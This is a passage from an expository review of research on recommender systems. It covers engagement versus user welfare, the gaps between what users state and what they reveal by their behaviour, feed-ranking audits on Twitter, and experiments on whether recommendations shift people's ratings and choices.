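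The model shows how engagement can mislead, but not how often it does, since nobody has measured p and q for a real platform in this way. It assumes users can judge in advance what a visit is worth to them, but someone who underestimates how long they will stay may keep visiting even when their utility is negative. The model also treats tastes as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that recommendations change them.

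### Steering an algorithm by refusing

If a platform optimises only for engagement, its users may have to correct it themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks when doing so is worth the effort. In the paper, a user's considered self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and their impulsive self decides how long to engage with it.

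In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep everyone listening for longer, so an algorithm that maximises listening time favours them. Other users do want to hear the singer, and at first the algorithm cannot distinguish them from users who want calm music. It updates its estimate each time someone accepts or refuses a song.

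The listener can refuse the singer's songs. If people who want calm music make up a large enough share of users, the algorithm plays calm music from the start, because too many users would be ready to refuse the singer's songs. Otherwise, it starts with the singer, and the listener has to give up some enjoyment to correct it.

Let calm music be worth 10 to the listener and the singer 8. Accepting the singer brings 8 at every step. Refusing brings nothing now, but then 10 at every later step. If the listener values each step at a fraction γ of the one before, refusing is worthwhile when:

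10γ / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

This requires γ to be above 0.8. Shirali converts γ into an effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the listener takes into account. The general condition is:

horizon > value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

In this example, the horizon must be longer than five steps. If the singer were worth 9, the horizon would have to be longer than ten steps, because the listener would gain less from each later step and give up more now. Users who look far enough ahead lose only a fixed amount while they correct the algorithm. The others keep accepting the tempting item, and their losses grow for as long as they use the service.

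A button that takes a little effort to press can make this easier, because people who are happy with the recommendation have no reason to press it. Suppose pressing the button lowers the listener's payoff by 0.2, and people listen to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. The listener can then press the button and still accept the singer almost half the time without making the singer worth recommending. The horizon needed falls from 5 steps to about 3.1. In this formula, a button that took no effort would reduce it slightly more, but on a real platform people might press such a button carelessly.

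Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real users are less sure of their tastes and of how the algorithm will react. Someone who refuses a song and hears the same singer again ten minutes later may reasonably conclude that refusing is pointless. The result therefore probably overstates how easily people can steer a real service, but it gives designers a reason to make refusing easy and to respond to refusals quickly.

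### Telling goals from mistakes

Both models start from an assumption about which behaviour is a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot establish this. The paper describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

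Nadia watches videos until two in the morning. She may want to do this and be good at getting what she wants. She may hate it and be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Or she may not care about anything and simply watch videos until two. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, and watching her in new situations does not help tell them apart, because an observer can extend each one to cover whatever she does next. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is a rule for turning reward functions into behaviour.

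Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A program that describes Nadia's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that she wants to do exactly what she does, or that she wants nothing, so the absurd explanations are among the shortest. Reversing both her wishes and her planner also takes very little code, so we cannot use simplicity to tell even whether she likes something or hates it.

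A sensible explanation would have to describe her actual biases, such as how much a cliffhanger affects her compared with an autoplay countdown, and that probably takes a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the program would be longer and give informal arguments for this. One is that people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements.

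Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few, combined with enough data, would be sufficient. The Bradley-Terry formula already contains one: people choose the worse option only by accident, and do so less often when the difference between the options is bigger. This rules out the possibility that Nadia always does the opposite of what she wants, but it also treats a mistake she makes every night as something she wants. Other researchers have allowed for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimated them together with preferences.

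Surveys and breaks help in the same way, by adding both data and an assumption. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so the proof applies to it too. An observer could always claim that Nadia says the opposite of what she thinks. Her answers are informative only if the observer assumes that what people say when they are calm is usually close to what they want. Most people would accept that assumption for late-night videos, but it is less obvious for a viewer who says she wants more documentaries because she would like to be the kind of person who watches them. Her considered answer may reflect embarrassment as much as preference, and treating it as the truth could fill her page with films she'll never enjoy.

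### Do estimated preferences justify recommendations?

Even if a system estimates someone's preferences correctly, acting on that estimate may not be good for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommenders has no coherent answer to whether it is. Researchers commonly say that recommenders estimate what users prefer in order to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this description is also a moral justification, because it implies that recommenders make people better off and that being better off means having one's preferences satisfied.

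The justification assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences and that satisfying those preferences improves their welfare. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that later work in behavioural science and philosophy contradicts. Either assumption can fail. Someone may keep watching moreish videos when they would prefer to stop, so their choices don't reveal their preferences. Nadia may choose a film because she wrongly believes it is a comedy, and have a miserable evening even though she got the film she preferred.

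Their description of the field seems fair. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) likewise reports that the usual accuracy measures treat behaviour as the truth about how satisfied people are, though it also cites a growing literature that objects to this. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) is an exception to Khosrowi and Beck's claim that most research has no explicit theory of welfare. It aims to maximise welfare instead of clicks, using information about prices. But it still relies on choices to reveal what is good for people. It infers welfare from a standard model of choice, in which the odds of choosing one film over another do not depend on what else is available, and it acknowledges that this may not always hold.

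The best reply to Khosrowi and Beck is that preferences can be the right standard if they are informed. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes this position in a debate among economists and philosophers. Informed preferences are, roughly, those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Nadia's informed preference would not be for the film she mistook for a comedy. Two of the objections that the article answers apply directly to recommenders. One is that such theories assume a rational agent hidden inside each person, which resembles the considered self in the two-selves model. The other is that nobody can feasibly reconstruct a person's informed preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is a formal version of this objection.

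If this defence succeeds, preference satisfaction remains a reasonable goal, but that does not show that existing recommenders pursue it. A service would still have to say which preferences count and provide evidence that its signals track them. Khosrowi and Beck could accept this, since they call for research to give recommenders a coherent foundation in welfare. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to services that treat clicks or viewing time as preferences without further evidence, and less strongly to a service that checks its estimates against what people think of their choices the next day. That service would also need to explain why the next day's opinion should count for more.

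The problem grows when a recommender serves many people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that any system based on collaborative filtering combines users' preferences mechanically, and that someone has to decide whose preferences count and when. Designers can't leave that decision to a formula. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to the common practice of aligning AI systems with people's preferences. They would rather align these systems with standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm. That would avoid treating every preference as a reason to act, but people would then have to agree on the standards.

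A service could also give up the claim about welfare and defend itself more modestly. Nadia has thousands of films to choose from, and almost any personalised list is more useful to her than an alphabetical one. She can stop using the service whenever she likes, so her staying suggests that it does her some good. These are reasonable grounds for having a recommender, but they are little evidence of how well it serves her. In the two-selves model, the user keeps visiting as utility falls from 4 to 0, and leaves only when a visit would make her worse off.

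## Comparing what users do with what they say they want

People may keep using a service even though they dislike much of what it shows them. To find out how often this happens, researchers have recorded what people do with recommended items and asked whether they wanted to see them. Most of this work concerns social media, where an algorithm ranks the posts each user sees.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' opinions

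By default, Twitter (now called X) ranked posts by how likely each user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering on a post for two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological timeline, which showed the newest posts from the accounts they followed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two timelines for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked timeline while hiding the page. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's interface for outside software to fetch the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed.

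Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated its slant and its hostility towards the other side. The table shows how much higher the engagement-ranked tweets scored than the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

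| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

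If the ratings follow bell curves, a difference of 0.75 means a political tweet from the engagement-ranked timeline would be angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 70% of the time. The differences in what readers wanted are much smaller. A difference of 0.18 means they would prefer the chronological political tweet about 55% of the time. Across all tweets, however, readers slightly preferred the engagement-ranked ones.

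People's behaviour favoured the engagement-ranked timeline much more strongly than their stated preferences did. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected evidence on feed ranking after a workshop with specialists from seven platforms. It cites a 2022 paper on a long-term experiment in which Twitter kept some users on a chronological timeline. Those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. Some of that gap may have little to do with preference, since a chronological timeline can run out of new posts from the accounts someone follows.

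Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of a reader's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more, then kept the ten highest. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-ranked timeline, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement-ranked timeline.

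With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, so the tie-breaking rule matters. If someone wants six tweets, rejects six and is indifferent to eight, the timeline has to include four of those eight. Milli and colleagues first broke ties at random. When they chose the less hostile tweets instead, hostility fell sharply and the timeline did not become more one-sided. A platform would also have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, including polite posts from the other side that may have been rare in this sample.

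The same person supplied all the ratings of a tweet, so someone irritated by it might call it hostile and also say they did not want it. Milli and colleagues partly addressed this by having a language model, GPT-4, judge the tweets as well, with similar results. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also compared timelines at one moment, so it cannot show how people's views would change after months of using either timeline.

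### Choosing news for someone else

People might answer differently if asked what a good feed should contain. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they naturally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as untrustworthy news sites, conspiracy pages and extremely partisan pages. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not engage with such posts significantly more.

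The results come from only 20 people, all of whom engaged with low-quality news that they had said they did not want. Kim and colleagues excluded four people who showed no such gap. Their recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks did show it, but the test was probably lenient. It counted anyone who engaged with a kind of low-quality content to which they had given one coin or none. Participants divided ten coins among eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so if each kind of source counted separately, someone who valued all the posts equally could meet the criterion with one click. The instructions also encouraged a gap by telling participants to react instinctively in one task and to think about an ideal feed in the other.

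Participants might also have claimed to want serious news because it made them look responsible. To limit this, Kim and colleagues interviewed them and asked them to design a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants described an ideal feed for that person, then ranked or discarded 15 posts while explaining their choices. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement.

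The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than random selections did, and had more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying. But four produced feeds close to the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy, educational news but did not know which sources were reliable. Asking people like them to choose individual posts would not give them the feed they say they want.

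Asking people to design a feed for someone else reduces the pressure to look good, but it measures what they think others should see. Nadia might put a science article at the top of an 18-year-old's feed without wanting to read it herself. This could explain why the participants' feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked one, whereas the stated-preference timelines on Twitter, where users chose for themselves, contained fewer opposing views. The available posts also differed, since Kim and colleagues had made sure that their 15 posts covered both sides.

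### Clicks that end in disinterest

Users can also click on an item out of real interest and end up annoyed. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use "hesitation" for the period when users are unsure whether a recommended item interests them. They use "tolerance" for cases where users spend time on the item, realise that they don't want it and carry on for a while anyway.

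Two surveys run through a Chinese website for software developers received 6,644 and 3,864 responses, of which 5,556 and 2,879 remained after excluding people who were unaware of recommender systems. Of these remaining respondents, 94% had hesitated over a recommendation. When they spent considerable time on an item and then found they were not interested, 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or that they had wasted their time. If this kept happening, 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform. The 70% figure is probably too high, because the question described a persistent annoyance and left out any reasons for staying.

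Zou and colleagues then looked for tolerance in logs from Taobao, a shopping site, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. On Taobao, they counted clicks on products that the person did not then buy, save or add to a basket. On Kuaishou, they counted videos that the person watched a smaller share of than usual. On both services, people with more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active the next.

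On Taobao, chance alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose Nadia clicks on about 50 products in a typical week and buys two. If she happens to click on 80 one week, she will have about 78 clicks without a purchase, and she will probably return to about 50 clicks the next week. The log would show high tolerance followed by a fall in activity, although nothing had annoyed her. On Kuaishou, people who were already losing interest in the app might both open it less often and watch less of each video. Watching longer videos also raises a person's measured tolerance.

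A field experiment on a Chinese video service provides better evidence. The service's ranking model had treated every click as a sign of interest. The experiment changed this so that a click counted fully only if the user watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. Two tests treated shorter views as a lack of interest, while two others treated them as weak interest, with less weight the further they fell below the user's usual share. Each test lasted seven days and included 80,000 users, with a control group of similar size. The main measure was next-day retention, the share of users active on one day who return the next.

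| How the model treated short views | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of interest, first group | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Lack of interest, second group | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak interest, first group | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak interest, second group | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily changes in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, and Zou and colleagues do not report margins of error. Judging by the daily scatter, none of the four results alone is clearly different from zero. The 28 daily figures average about 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.9% if the days are independent. Many users probably appear on several days, so the true interval is likely wider. The new rule may well have improved retention slightly, but the experiment is too small to show which version works better.

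Time on the service fell in three of the four groups. Zou and colleagues suggest that users were wasting less time, which is plausible, but they did not ask whether anyone was more satisfied. The experiment also does not show that tolerance caused the gain. The old model learned only from clicks, and adding viewing time might have improved its recommendations even if nobody had regretted a click.

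### Surveys that train a predictor

Some platforms ask users directly by showing a short survey next to a small random sample of posts, with a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" They then train a model to predict how each user would answer for every other post, and add the prediction to the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Random sampling is an advantage because a small minority of users produces most of the clicks and comments on a platform.

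One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. This is low, but still useful to a platform choosing from thousands of posts. If the scores follow bell curves, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get answers averaging 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. That is about twice the difference in how much readers wanted the political tweets in the Twitter audit. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some content or users than for others, so it might predict Nadia's opinion of cat videos well but her opinion of political posts badly.

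### Buttons for rejecting recommendations

Few people use controls such as a "not interested" button, but Cunningham and colleagues report that when they do, their choices agree well with survey answers and measures of quality. Pressing the button is also more deliberate than skipping an item, though it still doesn't reveal the user's reason. If Nadia presses it on a horror trailer, she may dislike horror films or may have already seen that one.

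In 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a study of YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, the button sent one of YouTube's feedback signals or no signal. Compared with sending no signal, "Not interested" prevented only 11% of later recommendations that resembled the rejected video, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

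The comparison group makes this good evidence that the controls had limited effects. But recommending a similar video is not always a mistake, since someone who rejects one cooking video may be happy to see others. Letting users specify whether they are rejecting the video, the channel or the subject would make the signal clearer, but would require an extra tap.

### Return visits as a target

A platform can also try to maximise retention over weeks or months. Opening an app is usually a more deliberate choice than watching the next video, which is why the considered self made that decision in the two-selves model. Retention also reflects effects that build up slowly. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of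 its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

Platforms usually test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests that short would have led YouTube to reject a change that later proved beneficial, and Facebook to remove rules that helped keep its users.

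Small changes in retention are also hard to detect. If half of users return the next day, an experiment needs nearly four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.1 percentage points. Platforms want to know how much weight to give likes, comments and dozens of other signals, and they cannot run an experiment that large for every combination of weights.

Users may return to a service because they are happy with it, out of habit, or because their friends use nothing else. Cunningham and colleagues found, from public evidence and the platforms' own long-term experiments, that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. They also report that ranking changes seldom affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to measure. A company that sees retention rise therefore cannot assume that its users are better off.

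A trial can combine surveys with behavioural measures. Northwestern University (2026) described a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a diversified feed that gave less prominence to extremely active users and toxic posts. Participants answered weekly surveys about their experience. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. If this holds more widely, platforms could remove some of the hostile content that attracts engagement without making their feeds less enjoyable.

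### Errors in what people say

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 700 of 1,000 viewers liked film A and 300 did not. If 1% of the satisfied viewers and 3% of the dissatisfied ones answer a survey, the service gets seven positive answers and nine negative ones, so 44% are positive. Only 600 of 1,000 viewers liked film B, but 2% of each group answer, so 60% of the answers are positive. The service would wrongly conclude that people liked film B more.

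Surveying viewers at random does not solve this, because the service cannot control who replies. If annoyed viewers were three times as likely to reply as satisfied ones for every film, all the scores would be too low but the films would still be ranked correctly. The ranking goes wrong when this ratio varies between films, for example because one has devoted fans. The service could give more weight to replies from groups that rarely respond, but it would have to assume that people in those groups who didn't reply had similar opinions to those who did.

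People may also describe the tastes they would like to have. Asking them to allocate coins helps a little, because giving more to documentaries means giving less to comedies. Letting their answers affect what they see would help more. In the Twitter audit, participants' answers did not change their own timelines. If Nadia's answers determined her page for the next week, she would see fewer comedies if she claimed to want documentaries. That would discourage answers meant only to impress, though she might still overestimate how many documentaries she would watch.

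Even an accurate survey can become less accurate once a platform ranks content by it. Suppose viewers' answers depend on how satisfied they are and on how charmingly the presenter asks for a good rating. At first, satisfaction varies between videos with a standard deviation of 1, and the effect of charm with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two are unrelated, the answers correlate with satisfaction at 0.96. Then the platform starts to promote videos with high scores, and presenters learn to ask more charmingly. If the standard deviation among promoted videos is 0.5 for satisfaction and 1 for the effect of charm, and the two are still unrelated, the correlation falls to 0.45. Average scores could keep rising while satisfaction stayed the same or fell.

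The platform could check for this by asking a small random group of users a different question that never affects the ranking, such as whether they were glad the next day that they had watched. If the main score rises for months but the answers do not improve, the score has probably stopped tracking satisfaction. The check would lose its value if managers rewarded staff for improving those answers.

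### Whether behaviour is more honest

Given these problems, it is reasonable to think that behaviour is the more reliable signal. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, partly because what people say may not predict what they do. If Nadia always asks for documentaries but always plays comedies, a comedy is the better prediction of what she will play tonight. People also left their feeds or used them less when platforms replaced engagement-based ranking with something closer to chronological order. Facebook users who were given such a feed in 2020 spent 20% less time on the site over the following three months, and Instagram users spent 10% less.

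People engage with posts for many reasons, including disagreement. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the site's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. A comment shows that a post provoked someone to write, but not that they wanted to see it or would like another.

Some kinds of behaviour fit people's stated values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and checked which posts X's algorithm was more likely to promote. People's stated values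 correlated on average at 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted.

Epstein and colleagues also recorded what participants did on X over the following 24 hours. The table shows how closely the values in the posts they acted on matched their own.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
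| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but the ranking code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every reply counted 27 times and every other action once, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight. An algorithm that gives replies this much weight could show people more of what they argue with.

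The evidence for that explanation is thin. Participants with usable data took 961 actions, which implies only about 65 replies, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation needs a causal test. The mismatch between people's values and the promoted posts was also much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Reposts are public, so they may match people's stated values so well partly because people choose both with an audience in mind.

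Deliberate actions, such as following an account or reposting something, match what people say they want far better than replies do. Similarly, the platform specialists at the workshop found that bookmarks, follows and long comments tended to be more valuable for retaining users than actions that took less effort or thought. Long comments are harder to interpret, though, because people also put effort into angry arguments.

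So when clicks and survey answers conflict, a service has little reason to always trust behaviour over statements. It could let users try two feeds for a week each and then choose which to keep. Nadia would know what both were like, and she would then have to use the one she chose. She might still choose the feed she found harder to stop using, so it would be worth asking her again a month later.

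## Whether recommendations change the tastes they measure

If Nadia tries two feeds for a week each, the trial may change her tastes as well as reveal them. An induced change is a change in preference caused by the system estimating or serving that preference. Experiments on induced change go back more than twenty years, but many measured something other than a lasting change in taste.

Suppose the film service predicts that Nadia will give a western 4.5 stars. The prediction may change her report, so that she rates the film 4.0 instead of 3.5 even though she enjoys it exactly as much as she would have otherwise. The service may also change her choice, if she watches the film only because it was at the top of the page. If, after months of recommended westerns, she starts looking for them on a service that has never recommended one to her, that would be good evidence that her taste has changed,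 because a new taste should remain when the recommendations stop. But tastes also drift for other reasons, so a log of her viewing could not show whether the recommendations changed hers.

### Ratings given next to a prediction

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether showing people a predicted rating affects the rating they then give. Participants' ratings shifted towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate, though participants could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions. They had already seen the films they were rating, so the prediction could not have changed how much they enjoyed them at the time, only how they remembered them or how they converted their opinions into star ratings.

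*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes three laboratory experiments. In two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The system's rating shifted their answers, and the third experiment examined the shift within individual participants. The shift was proportional to how far the researchers had altered the system's rating. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just moving towards any number they saw.

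Six years later, the same group looked for a way to display predictions that would remove the effect. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) had people rate jokes next to predictions from a working recommender. Some predictions were accurate, and the researchers had raised or lowered others by one star. Each participant saw one of seven displays. The table shows how much higher people's ratings were after a raised prediction than after a lowered one.

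| Display of the prediction | Difference in ratings, in stars |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Two values only | 0.45 |

The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart, so each star of false prediction moved ratings by about 0.2 to 0.4 stars. This shift is no larger than the ordinary scatter in repeated ratings, but it is a systematic error. Showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers weakened the effect, while vaguer predictions made no clear difference. The two-valued display may have done well partly because it conveys so little. If it only distinguishes good jokes from bad ones, moving a prediction from 4.5 to 3.5 stars might not change what people see.

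The advantage of graphics did not appear in a second experiment, in which people saw predictions as numbers or graphics and also answered in numbers or graphics. The format of the prediction made no detectable difference, but predictions shifted ratings more when they were in the same format as the answers. The gap between ratings after raised and lowered predictions averaged 0.75 stars when the formats matched and 0.52 when they did not.

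This result helps to separate changes in what people reported from changes in what they experienced. If a high prediction made a joke funnier, people should have rated it higher in either format. The 30% of the effect that disappeared when the formats differed therefore probably came from how people filled in the scale. For the remaining 70%, people may have found the joke funnier because they expected it to be, or they may have been unsure and treated the prediction as evidence. The difference between matched and unmatched formats was only just statistically significant, so the 30% is a rough figure.

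Even a changed report can mislead the service. Since the shift is roughly proportional to the alteration, a simple formula describes it:

rating = liking + k × (displayed prediction − liking)

In the joke experiments, k was between about 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose Nadia's liking for a film is 3.0, the service displays 4.0 and k is 0.4. She gives the film 3.4 stars. The prediction was off by a full star but appears to be off by only 0.6. Displaying predictions therefore makes them look more accurate than they are. The service also uses the inflated rating to make predictions for other people, a danger that Cosley and colleagues had pointed out. Someone who could plant false predictions might get real users to submit ratings that support them.

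The obvious remedy is to hide the prediction until the person has answered. Adomavicius and colleagues collected examples of sites, including IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, that instead displayed ratings next to where users entered their own.

None of these measurements shows whether the shift lasts, because people gave their ratings with the prediction in view or straight after the programme. To test whether it lasts, researchers could ask the same people to rate again a month later, with no prediction on the screen. If a false prediction raised ratings by 0.4 stars on the day and by 0.1 a month later, about a quarter of the shift would have lasted. But people may remember the inflated rating and repeat it, which would look like a lasting change. Letting them choose which comedian to hear next would be a better test, since a changed opinion of a comedian should affect that choice even if they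 have forgotten the rating.

### What six months of recommendations changed

The best field evidence on choices comes from MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues invited 4,572 of its active users to join an experiment in 2021. Their paper, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), analyses the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week.

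For each person, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. From each group, they randomly assigned one film to a control set, one to a survey-only set and one to a recommendation set. At most once a day, people who visited the site received a survey about ten films from the survey-only and recommendation sets. For each film they had not seen, they gave the rating they expected to give it and said how certain they were. The survey showed only each film's title and poster. The site's home page then showed eight "top picks", all from the recommendation set, with their predicted ratings.

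The design is useful because it includes films that appear only in the survey. A recommendation brings a film to someone's attention and implies that they will like it, while the survey only brings it to their attention. Comparing the two sets of films should therefore show how much the implication adds.

The table shows what share of films people watched during the study. It covers the groups of three films in which at least one had appeared in a survey or a recommendation. The first measure counts every film that people rated. The second counts only those with evidence that people had watched them recently, because the survey prompted people to rate films they had seen long before.

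| Set of films | Rated during the study | Recently watched |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.6% | 3.2% |

By the stricter measure, people were more than twice as likely to watch a recommended film as one they had only seen in a survey. The absolute effect was small. Of the 250 films in each set, including those that never reached the home page, people watched about four from the recommended set and about two from each of the others.

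Recommendations clearly changed which films people watched. It is less clear that they made people watch more films, because someone who spends an evening on a recommended film doesn't watch a control film that evening. If half of the extra viewing had replaced control films, the comparison would count those evenings twice, once as a gain for the recommended films and once as a loss for the control films.

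Aridor and colleagues attribute most of the effect to information. In their account, recommendations change what people believe about a film, and those beliefs guide what they watch. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. An expected rating one star higher was associated with a chance of watching 1.1 percentage points higher, and the chance was about 3 percentage points lower at the highest level of uncertainty than at the lowest.

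The direct evidence that recommendations changed beliefs is weaker. The registered plan, *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), predicted that a recommendation would make people more certain and bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. On average, neither effect was detectable. Both appeared among people who started out very uncertain, a pattern the plan had not predicted. For someone with the highest level of uncertainty, a recommendation lowered that uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating 0.055 stars closer to the prediction.

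Changes in belief this small would explain little of the increase in viewing. Given the links between beliefs and watching, they imply an increase of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, whereas recommendations raised viewing by at least 1.2 points more than the survey did. Aridor and colleagues point out that their test is conservative, because if a recommendation changed someone's mind enough to make them watch a film, that film dropped out of the second survey. The data may therefore leave out the largest changes in belief.

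But prominence and convenience could be a simpler explanation for part of the gap that Aridor and colleagues attribute to information. A place at the top of the home page gets more attention than one of ten entries in a survey, and a click on the poster there leads to a trailer and synopsis. Recommendations raised the share of films whose details people looked up from 1.2% to 5.7%, while the survey had no effect on that share. The latest version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), still concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced viewers.

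Whichever explanation is right, the experiment measured choices and expectations, not tastes. The researchers' model assumes that how much a person would enjoy each film is fixed, and that only the person's beliefs about it can change. Watching a film can still have lasting effects in this model because people also learn about similar films from it, and the data gave some support to that. Nadia might try one recommended Korean thriller, like it and go on to watch ten more. Her viewing would change permanently even though her taste had not, much as Stigler and Becker would have argued.

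The design would also miss most real changes in taste. The three sets had nearly equal predicted ratings and a random mix of genres. If recommended thrillers made Nadia like thrillers more in general, she would also like the thrillers in the control set more, and comparing the sets would cancel out much of the change. To detect it, researchers would have to assign genres to people at random, recommending more thrillers to some and more comedies to others. They would then stop the recommendations and, some months later, see what people chose from an unpersonalised page.

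### Simulated users whose tastes move

Running such an experiment for years would be expensive, and deliberately changing people's tastes raises ethical problems. Many researchers have used simulations instead, in which software plays both the recommender and its users. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a shared toolkit for this work, found 15 earlier simulation studies, 12 of which used software written for that study alone. Each study of filter bubbles defined the term differently, and simulations of echo chambers reached conflicting conclusions.

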